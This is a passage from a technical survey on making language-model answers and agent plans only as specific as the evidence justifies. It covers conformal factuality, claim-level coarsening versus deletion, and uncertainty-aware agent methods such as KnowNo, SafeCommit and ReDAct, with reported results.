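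This limit also applies to DRAG and Conformal Linguistic Calibration. Both broaden an answer only as far as the samples differ. If all 100 samples are 1898, there is only one set to describe, and no threshold can make the claim broader. Labelled questions show how often this happens, so the guarantee remains valid, but the accuracy it can guarantee is limited. A fixed cap or a rule such as Climbing, which moves up a tree one level at a time, can still reach the decade, because a tree has broader classes even when the model's samples agree. This is one reason a crude cap could beat Gemma's training.

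Larger models do not seem to make fewer errors that they repeat consistently across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all repeat the model's original wrong answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples fell sharply, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot reveal, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

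A detector based on disagreement between samples did no better than chance on self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88 percent of the time when the samples varied, and 46 percent of the time when they did not. The second figure follows almost from the definition, since these errors involve no disagreement. Other detectors' drop in performance, including that of detectors that read the model's internal activity, is more informative.

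Tan and colleagues propose consulting a second model, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent. Adding a detector that reads a second model's internal activity raised the score for detecting the 8-billion-parameter Llama's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Tan and colleagues used this method only to flag errors. Pooling samples from several models before looking for a shared value might also help with coarsening, since a second model that dated Urey's birth to 1893 would have changed the shared answer to "the 1890s".

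Reasoning before answering may make agreement among a model's answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, keeping each model otherwise the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent on one set of mathematics problems. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made errors.

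Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting, but the remaining errors look more certain to a rule that uses agreement to measure confidence. The tests covered only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether reasoning has the same effect on questions about dates and places. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of hard science questions where more than 80 percent of its samples agreed, which is about the level of agreement that Ellinger and Groh's rule accepts.

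### Training on correct answers instead

A developer can train with the correct answers instead of relying on agreement. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) do this in *InFact*, using 3,000 questions that have correct answers at several levels of specificity. Their main aim is to stop a model that knows "Honolulu" from answering "the United States", which is the reverse of coarsening. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, so the most specific earns 1, the next 0.71 and the third 0.58. A refusal earns 0 and an error earns −1.

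This reward would still favour a coarser answer when the model is unsure, because a second-level answer has the higher expected reward once it is about 1.17 times as likely to be right as a first-level one. But in an earlier training stage, the model learns to replace a correct but vague answer with the next more specific one, and a wrong answer with "I don't know". A model that gives the wrong day in the right year therefore learns at this stage to say "I don't know" instead of giving the year.

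For Llama 3.1 8B, the two stages raised accuracy on GRANOLA questions from 61 to 75 percent and informativeness from 53 to 64. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 54 to 70 percent. But the model answered only about two thirds of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 54 to 47 percent. As a side effect of training, 13 percent of a sample of 200 mistakes were much longer than the original model's answers, and *InFact* suggests the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information.

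Training a model on the correct detail also carries a risk that agreement-based targets avoid. If the model has never learned the detail, the training rewards it for stating something it does not know. Ellinger and Groh cite evidence that teaching a model new facts this way may lead it to make things up more often, so they use only details that the model already produces or recognises.

### How specific are the wrong answers?

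Without a hierarchy, it is hard to measure whether models give too much detail. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) scores any text from 0 to 100, with lower values for finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. The method places each phrase in a geometric space, with broad concepts near the centre and narrow ones further out. It then compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference terms, and a model trained on the GRANOLA answers converts the result into a score. The method correctly orders two answers to the same question by level of detail 89 percent of the time.

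Ellinger and colleagues scored the specificity of answers from five open models, one of them in two modes, to 16,689 questions, with lower scores meaning more specific answers. The models' wrong answers were slightly more specific than their correct ones, averaging 66.0 against 69.6. The reference answers were also more specific for the questions the models got wrong, averaging 45.8 against 59.4, so the models failed more often when a question called for fine detail. The small gap in the models' own answers fits the idea that they overcommit, but it may be due more to harder questions.

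The score is also a rough guide to human judgement. When Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was more specific, Granuscore matched their choice for 58 percent of pairs, word count for 64 percent, and the two combined for 70 percent.

Ministral's jump from 38.4 to 74.5 percent is stronger evidence of excess detail, because the same answers were scored at two levels. However, Ministral is a small open model, and the largest models in these studies, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 4 31B, are also open. Kalai and colleagues tested leading closed models and counted errors and refusals, but did not measure how many wrong answers would have been right at a coarser level. It is therefore still unclear how often the strongest models of late 2026 give a wrong day when they know the year. Applying a fixed cap to their answers would be an easy way to find out.

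## How can a long text be made vaguer only where it is doubtful?

A biography or report contains dozens of statements, and a single decision to release or withhold the whole text treats them all alike. Suppose a biography makes 50 statements, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right. It will contain 2.5 errors on average, and its chance of containing none is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. A system that withholds any text likely to contain an error would withhold this biography, including about 47 or 48 true statements.

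A single sentence can contain both true and false claims. In February 2023, an answer from Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first had been taken nearly two decades earlier. Goren and colleagues point out that the sentence would have been correct, and still informative, if it had said only that the telescope had taken such pictures.

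Methods for long texts start by splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" becomes three claims, about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth. A language model usually splits the text. The system can then keep, delete or coarsen each claim separately.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Deletion is the simplest treatment. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, gave it a statistical guarantee. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

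1. Have a language model write the text and split it into claims.
2. Score each claim, for instance by sampling five more texts and counting how many of them contain it.
3. Delete every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. Have the model merge the remaining claims into a fluent text.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of texts whose claims people have checked. For each text, the method finds the lowest threshold at which no false claim remains. It then uses the k-th smallest of these thresholds, as in split conformal prediction. After filtering at that threshold, a new text from the same source contains no false claim with probability at least 1 − α. A safe threshold always exists because deleting every claim leaves an empty text, which counts as correct.

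Removing one confidently repeated error can mean deleting many true claims. Suppose a text has four true claims, with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3, and one false claim. If the false claim scores 1, a threshold of 2 removes only that claim. If it scores 4, the threshold has to be 5, which also removes two of the true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 and annotated 50 of its answers by hand for each of three datasets. On biographies from FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, only 25 to 30 percent of the original texts were free of errors. Deleting about half of the claims raised that share to about 80 percent. On real Google searches, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

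Their proof covers any procedure that makes a text progressively less specific until it says nothing, so it would also allow replacing a full date with "born in 1942". They implemented only deletion, which makes the text as a whole less specific but removes each doubtful claim entirely. In one example, their method removed a wrong birth date from a Canadian journalist's biography, leaving nothing about when he was born.

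### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee holds on average over texts, so it can fail for particular subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested it on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and grouped them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. A threshold that depends on features of the request restored the guarantee within each group. It kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

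Cherian and colleagues also found that existing methods deleted too much. On medical questions, these methods kept an average of 24 percent of the claims under a 90 percent guarantee. The researchers raised this to 39 percent by combining four confidence scores, weighted to keep as many claims as possible. They then let the guarantee vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63 percent guarantee left nearly all of it. Their system chooses a level that should keep at least 70 percent of the claims and reports that level to the user. The reported levels ranged from 50 to 85 percent and matched the observed frequencies well.

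However, an accurately reported 63 percent certainty does not help a user who needs 90 percent. For the biographies, the scores separated true from false claims so poorly that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per text in their main results. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this work by rescaling the scores for each request so that one threshold can be used for all requests.

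A system that deletes doubtful claims can score well by deleting everything, just as a classifier can avoid errors by always answering with the root. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the usual measure counts an empty text as factual. Even when they gave models a reference text to work from, they found many empty or uninformative answers at strict factuality targets. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between factuality and informativeness for systems that search for evidence in several stages.

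Chen and colleagues also found two ways the guarantee can fail. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on texts from another model, the share of error-free texts could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the right proportion of these false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left far more texts empty.

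### Coarsening each claim

Selective Abstraction, which Goren and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one where it can:

1. Have the model write the text and split it into claims.
2. Ask the model for its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, have the model write a series of ever vaguer versions and give its confidence in each.
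4. Keep the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold. If there is none, drop the claim.
5. Have the model rebuild a text from the chosen statements.

This is close to Climbing, except that the model writes the path up the tree as it goes. For "born in Warsaw, Poland", the path is "born in Poland", then "born in Europe". In tests, the models wrote four or five versions per claim on average. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that in 96.2 percent of them, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. Most of the other steps changed a different part of the claim.

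A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, shows what the threshold does:

| Threshold | Wrong claims | Retained information | Birth, as given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 4 August 1899, St. Paul |
| 75 | 38% | 68% | 1890s, St. Paul |
| 98 | 17% | 18% | 1890s |

Cukor was born in New York on 7 July 1899. At a threshold of 75, the method coarsened the wrong birth date into a correct decade but left the wrong birthplace and a full date of death, 11 August 1993, which is ten years too late. A threshold of 98 removed these errors, but also most of the biography, which now says that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

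### Measuring the information in a claim

Free text has no fixed list of leaves to count, so Goren and colleagues count entries in Wikidata instead. They take the claim's subject out and ask how many entities of the same kind fit what is left:

information = 1 − log(entities that fit the claim) / log(all entities of that kind)

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 1 − 9.92/16.33, or 0.39, where 9.92 and 16.33 are the natural logarithms of 20,313 and 12,352,844. "Born in England" scores 0.28, and a claim that fits everybody, such as "is a person", scores 0. The retained information of an edited text is the total score of its claims divided by the total score of the original's claims.

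This is the same formula as for label hierarchies, and it has the same weakness of treating all entities as equally likely. The counts are also rough, because Wikidata covers mostly notable people and many entries lack a birthplace. Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access estimate the counts independently for 500 claims. The scores from the agent's counts were within 0.05 of the scores from Wikidata for only half of the claims. The average gap was 0.135, which is larger than the difference in score between "London" and "England". The errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out on average, so the measure is better suited to comparing methods over thousands of claims than to judging a single edit.

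### Coarsening against deletion

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 questions from LongFact, a collection of prompts for long answers on subjects from astronomy to computer science. They plotted risk, the share of claims without support in Wikipedia, against the amount of information retained, and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much smaller this area was with Selective Abstraction than with two alternatives. "Deletion" removes claims below the threshold, and "rewriting" has the model revise each doubtful claim freely instead of choosing from a series of versions.

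| Model | Deletion, biographies | Deletion, LongFact | Rewriting, biographies | Rewriting, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Coarsening beat deletion for every model on both collections. Its advantage over rewriting, in which the model simply makes its doubtful claims vaguer, was smaller, and for gpt-oss-120b on biographies there was none, so rewriting already gets much of the benefit. Rewriting the whole text in one go worked less well, as did DRAG, which merges several sampled answers. At the same level of retained information, DRAG left an average of 16 more wrong claims per hundred in biographies and 26 more on LongFact.

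This approach depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. Goren and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence with two alternatives on biographies the model wrote. One is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the claim. The other, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the claim is true.

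| Confidence score | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Chance of ranking a true claim above a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 44.3 | 74% |
| Word probabilities | 52.3 | 69% |
| P(True) | 69.4 | 35% |

Stated confidence did best, though it still ranked a false claim above a true one about a quarter of the time. P(True) did worse than chance. The benefit of coarsening did not depend on which confidence measure was used. When both methods used word probabilities, the area was 26.8 percent smaller for coarsening than for deletion, almost the same reduction as with stated confidence.

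Goren and colleagues also set the threshold for a target risk, using the calibration method they had developed for Climbing. This limits the share of claims that are wrong, whereas conformal factuality limits the share of texts that contain any wrong claim. At a risk of 5 percent, a text of 50 claims would still contain two or three errors. The proof assumes that claims are exchangeable, but claims in one text are often wrong together, for instance when the model confuses two people with the same name. A thousand claims from 20 biographies are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand claims that each come from a different biography.

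### When deletion does almost as well

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of a simpler method, compositional selective specificity. A scorer estimates how well the available evidence supports each claim and a single coarser version of it. The method keeps the original claim if its score passes one threshold, otherwise uses the coarser version if that passes another, and omits the claim if neither passes.

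Calibration picks the pair of thresholds with the highest utility among those that keep the share of unsupported claims below 10 percent, with a margin for chance. Huang and colleagues do not call this a full conformal guarantee, because they choose and check the thresholds on the same data.

Their utility gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported coarse one, 0 for an omission and −1 for an unsupported claim, averaged over all the claims in the draft. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which produced 11,705 claims:

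| Method | Claims in the output | Supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Coarsening with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

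Withholding whole answers scored far lower than leaving the drafts alone. Most of the improvement from 0.846 to 0.913 came from removing unsupported claims, since deletion alone reached 0.902. The published totals imply that the calibrated method kept about 10,824 claims unchanged, about the same number as deletion, and added about 260 coarse ones. Those coarse claims, about 2 percent of the total, account for coarsening's entire advantage over deletion here.

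The last row shows why there were so few. Even with perfect knowledge, only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims in the drafts could be replaced with a coarse version that the evidence supported, and the rest had to be deleted. Perfect deletion would have scored 0.923, so coarsening could have added at most 0.013. Selective Abstraction had more room to help, because it offers several vaguer versions of each claim and most of the texts it edited contained far more errors.

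Huang and colleagues fixed the worth of a coarse claim at 0.6, whether it loses a day from a date or everything but the century. The totals allow the scores to be recalculated for other values:

| Worth of a supported coarse claim | Deletion | Calibrated coarsening | Fixed-threshold coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.746 |
| 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.799 |
| 0.6 | 0.902 | 0.913 | 0.852 |
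| 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The calibrated method's small lead over deletion is robust, because it disappears only if a coarse claim is worth less than about 0.07. The fixed thresholds produced about 2,100 coarse claims, and their rank depends heavily on what a coarse claim is worth. They score worse than the unedited draft if that value is below about 0.57, and they beat deletion if it is above about 0.88.

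The ranking of the methods also depends on the penalty for an unsupported claim. About 6 percent of the coarse claims that the calibrated method added were unsupported, compared with 1.2 percent of the claims that deletion kept, because the coarse claims replaced the most doubtful part of the draft. If an unsupported claim lost 20 points instead of 1, the fixed thresholds would score 0.73, deletion 0.69 and calibrated coarsening 0.67. Thresholds calibrated for that penalty would presumably do better, but the ones chosen for low stakes are unsuitable for a user with high stakes.

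Calibrated thresholds also did better than fixed ones in three smaller runs, one on LongFact and two on questions that require combining several facts. None of these runs included deletion, so they add no evidence to the comparison with it.

### Remaining faults

A false claim that the model is sure of passes through all these methods unchanged, as Cukor's date of death did. Coarsening also does little for a text that was nearly right to begin with. Goren and colleagues showed AI judges 100 pairs of edited and unedited texts, and the judges found the edited one more useful in 58 cases and the unedited one in 21. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, they preferred the unedited text by 12 to 3. In many of those cases, both texts were about equally correct and the unedited one had more detail. (Whether human readers trust a vaguer text is a separate matter.)

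Editing one claim can make another unclear. If the method removes the name of a film, readers can't tell what a later claim about "the film" refers to. Goren and colleagues found 114 such dependencies among 619 claims in ten biographies, but only four left a claim unclear after editing. The problem is probably worse in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends conformal factuality to reasoning because the original method checks each claim independently.

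Rebuilding the text can also introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the final text assumes that merging the claims neither adds nor removes any. Goren and colleagues had AI judges compare 500 rebuilt texts with the roughly 24,400 statements that went into them. The texts fully preserved 95.6 percent of the statements, lost some detail from 2.0 percent, omitted 2.1 percent and distorted 0.2 percent. There were 46 distortions, or about one for every eleven texts. The judges did not check whether rebuilding had added claims.

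A rewrite can also keep the facts but change how certain they sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed the expressed certainty in 24 to 64 percent of the paraphrases, depending on the model and the material, and most raised it more often than they lowered it. One report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. The study tested ordinary paraphrasing, but its results suggest that words like "probably" may also be lost when a text is rebuilt from a list of claims.

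The measured error rates depend on automatic fact-checkers. Goren and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 500 claims. Of the claims it marked as supported, 92.2 percent were correct, and it marked 90.5 percent of all correct claims as supported. It counts a claim as wrong if Wikipedia has no evidence for it, so a true birth date that is missing from Wikipedia counts as an error, while the decade may count as supported. Part of the measured benefit of coarsening could come from this rule rather than greater accuracy.

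Editing dozens of claims takes time. On ten biographies, Selective Abstraction raised the average time for gpt-oss-120b from 109 to 281 seconds, even with many steps running in parallel. At a threshold of 80, the share of wrong claims fell from 81 to 64 percent, and the texts kept 76 percent of their information. Letting the model reason for longer took 231 seconds and lowered the share of wrong claims only to 79 percent, but it gave up no detail. Chen and colleagues found that when a reference text is available, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another can score claims as well as large language models. They report a more than hundredfold saving in computation, although their figures for a single scoring call imply about thirtyfold.

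## What is the equivalent of a coarser answer for an agent's plan?

A classifier that is unsure whether a photograph shows a golden retriever can answer "dog", which is correct whenever "golden retriever" is. An agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, eventually has to do something specific. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The plan "put a bowl in the microwave" covers both, but the robot will have to pick one up, and the metal bowl could start a fire.

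A vague plan is therefore only as safe as the ways of carrying it out. The robot needs only one safe bowl if it can tell which one is safe, but otherwise both must be safe to rule out an unsafe choice.

### Vague plans in classical planning

Classical planning makes this distinction exact. It studies how a program can find a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. In least-commitment planning, the program leaves a detail open until something forces a choice. A plan for getting dressed might require each sock to go on before its shoe, without specifying which foot comes first. The planner accepts this plan only if every order it allows reaches the goal.

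In hierarchical planning, the planner first solves a simplified version of the problem and then fills in the details. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) gives examples of such simplification. "Book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" can both become "book accommodation", and entering a username and then a password can become "log in".

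If a detailed plan works, a simplified version of it should work too, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Yang, Tenenberg and Woods show in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning* that a property of this kind holds for AbTweak, a planner that combines simplification with least commitment. This property saves work because the planner can ignore detailed plans that match no simplified solution.

An agent that commits to a vague plan needs the opposite guarantee. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) study hierarchies in which every abstract solution can be turned into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. They give sufficient conditions for this property that a program can check efficiently. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they say that this is a strong requirement and that hierarchies often fail to meet it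 in practice. For example, "book a flight, then book accommodation" looks like a solution if flights and rooms are both available, but it cannot be carried out if the cheapest flight costs €300, the cheapest room costs €150 and the budget is €400.

An approach called angelic semantics gives each high-level action two bounds. One covers every outcome some way of performing the action might reach, and the other covers only outcomes the agent can certainly reach. Suppose the agent plans to book a flight and a room. It knows of a flight for €300 and a room for €150, and prices could turn out to be as low as €200 and €100. With a budget of €500, it can commit to the plan before working out the details, since the options it knows of total €450. With €250 it can drop the plan, because even the lowest prices total €300. With €400 it has to look up the prices before committing.

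"Angelic" means assuming that whoever fills in the details will choose in the agent's favour. This is reasonable when the agent itself will make the choice and will know its options. The robot that cannot tell the bowls apart does not know its options, so it needs the stricter standard of least commitment. Any such guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the actions. Banihashemi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write simplified descriptions. It made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail such as the view from a room, but made more when it had to merge alternative actions or sequences. They did not formally verify the results, so a vague plan from a language model may be impossible to carry out in detail.

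### Asking which action is right

Ren and colleagues built a system called KnowNo, in which the robot asks a person when it is unsure:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidences.
3. Split conformal prediction turns the confidences into a prediction set.
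4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

"The plastic bowl or the metal bowl" is a coarser answer in the usual sense, but the robot asks a person to choose between the two instead of acting on it. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the set of options lacks the right one, so the guarantee for the set also applies to the task.

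In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. It completed the task in 74 percent of trials, close to the target of 75 percent, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 percent of steps, and at least once in 92 percent of trials. In a kitchen test, the robot chose the right action in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent, because it sometimes failed to carry out the action, which the guarantee does not cover. Replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, kept the rate of correct choices at 87 percent but raised the share of trials with a question from 67 to 86 percent.

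The number of options in the set is a crude basis for deciding whether to ask the user. If the options are Coke and Sprite and the user would be happy with either, asking wastes their time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a newer method that picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain justifies interrupting them. With four equally likely intentions, a question that separates two from the other two gains 1 bit of information, while a question that checks for only one of them gains 0.81 bits on average. They also stress that questions suit ambiguous requests. When the agent lacks a fact that the user may not know either, it should look it up.

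### Committing to fewer steps

An agent can also be specific about its next few actions and leave the rest of the plan open. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared long and short commitments in two simulated worlds. In one, the agent has to find a coin in one of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, based on the household simulation ALFWorld, it has to move an object from one room to another.

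An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal and replans when the simulator rejects an action. A "conservative" agent relies only on what it has observed, so it might plan to enter an unexplored room, look around and plan again. Both usually solved about the same share of problems. In the coin search, when the agents had no information about the layout, the aggressive agents failed far more often and saved few calls to the language model. When the agents received accurate statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of cases, the aggressive agents needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the conservative ones.

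Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is compared with an extra call. When the model writes the whole plan itself, each call is one attempt. Suppose a conservative agent solves a problem in ten calls with no failures, and an aggressive one solves it in six. Five of those six attempts must have failed, so the aggressive agent made four fewer calls but had five more failures. It is better only if a failure is less than 0.8 times as bad as an extra call.

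In the household simulation, however, the conservative version failed more often than the aggressive one when the model wrote a formal description of the world and a separate program worked out the plan. Models also treated the statistics almost as facts. This did little harm because Huang and colleagues had calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, but they did not test incorrect ones.

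A compromise method started aggressively and switched after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the plans itself, this method reduced failures and needed almost as few calls as the aggressive one. Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments where mistakes are easy to undo, as when navigating a familiar website, and short ones for work such as a laboratory protocol, but they have not tested this advice in real settings. In their simulations a rejected action leaves the world unchanged, so the results measure how often agents failed but not how much harm the failures would do. Even a one-step plan can be dangerous if that step deletes a folder.

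### Checking before acting

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, apply the stricter standard, that an action must be safe whatever the unknown details turn out to be. Their method is meant for agents whose stored memories may be out of date or falsified:

1. The agent lists possible states of the world and discards those that score as too implausible. It sets the cutoff by split conformal prediction.
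2. It takes an action only if the action is safe in every remaining state.
3. If no action passes, it makes a low-risk check that should rule out the states standing in the way, and then repeats the test.
4. If no useful check is left, it waits, refers the matter to a person or declines to act.

Suppose an agent's memory lists a folder's files as disposable and an email address as approved. The folder may now hold shared results, and an attacker may have planted the address. The agent can check who owns the folder before deleting it, and look up the address before sending anything. Asking the user "Are you sure?" might not settle either question. The test in step 2 is the worst-case rule from the discussion of stakes, with only two outcomes, safe and unsafe.

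If the remaining states include the true one with a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent takes an unsafe action in at most 5 percent of cases. Akewar and Ranjan tested this only in a simulator, with three to six possible states, three possible actions and checks that always gave the right result:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
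| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Make up to one check of a random state, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Without checks, SafeCommit looks as safe as the full method only because it often falls back to doing nothing, and the guarantee counts every fallback as safe. It acted in 47.2 percent of cases, and about 5.3 percent of those actions were unsafe, twice the share for the full method. Most of the improvement over acting on the most plausible state came from running any check, since even a random one removed nearly nine tenths of the unsafe actions. Choosing the check well roughly halved the number that remained.

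The agent's list of possible states must also include the true one. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the list in about 10 percent of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent, because calibration cannot add a state that the agent never considered. A real agent would have to compile the list from messy records, and its checks might give misleading results.

### Handing over to a stronger model

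A small model can also pass a difficult decision to a more capable one. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) have a small model propose each action. They measure its uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the words of the proposal, and if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model chooses the action instead. They set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per task, or at roughly 15 percent of steps.

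On 400 ALFWorld household tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the results were:

| Who decides | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Large model takes over at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Large model takes over at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model only | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The mixed system matched the large model at about a third of the cost. But random handovers gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, and the 3.8 points added by guiding handovers with uncertainty are too few to be conclusive for this pair of models. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that handovers guided by uncertainty beat random ones for the other pairs too. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the mixed system completed 95 percent of tasks, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5.2 alone.

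In the household tasks, the handovers tended to come late because the small model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on. By then, the large model had fewer steps left to correct the problem. If the mistake had been irreversible, help at that point might have been useless.

The decision to hand over should also depend on how much better the large model is likely to do. Under the standard rule, which Lin and colleagues give, the first model hands over when its expected loss is greater than the second model's plus the cost of asking. If the small model has a 60 percent chance of being right and the large one 62 percent, a handover gains almost nothing. If the chances are 80 and 99 percent, it gains much more, even though the small model is less uncertain. ReDAct accepts whatever the large model decides, so it does not help when both models are wrong.

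### Small risks over many steps

A classifier's error on one photograph does not usually affect the next, but an agent may need every step to succeed. If each step is 95 percent reliable and failures are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A 95 percent chance of completing the whole task would require each step to be about 99.74 percent reliable.

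Steps are rarely independent, however. Lin and colleagues describe two steps that depend on the same coin toss and each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25 percent chance of completing the task. But the actual chance is 50 percent if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. In both cases, 50 percent confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, so calibrated confidence in the steps does not ensure calibrated confidence in the task.

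In a test of an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a step counted as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would have no errors in those steps, but the actual figure was 62 percent. The prediction was too low because good steps tended to occur together.

Without assuming anything about how errors at different steps depend on each other, a safe upper bound on a plan's risk is the sum of its steps' risks. For twenty steps with a 5 percent risk each, that sum is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 5 percent limits each step to a 0.25 percent risk. At that level, split conformal prediction needs at least 399 calibration examples to rule out any option.

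KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks. For each calibration task, it takes the lowest confidence that the model gave the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task had confidences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.3. With 99 calibration tasks and a 90 percent target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and the robot uses it at every step. A new task has at least a 90 percent chance of scoring at or above that threshold, and if it does, the set includes the right option at every step. The proof treats each task as one example, so dependence between steps within a task does not matter.

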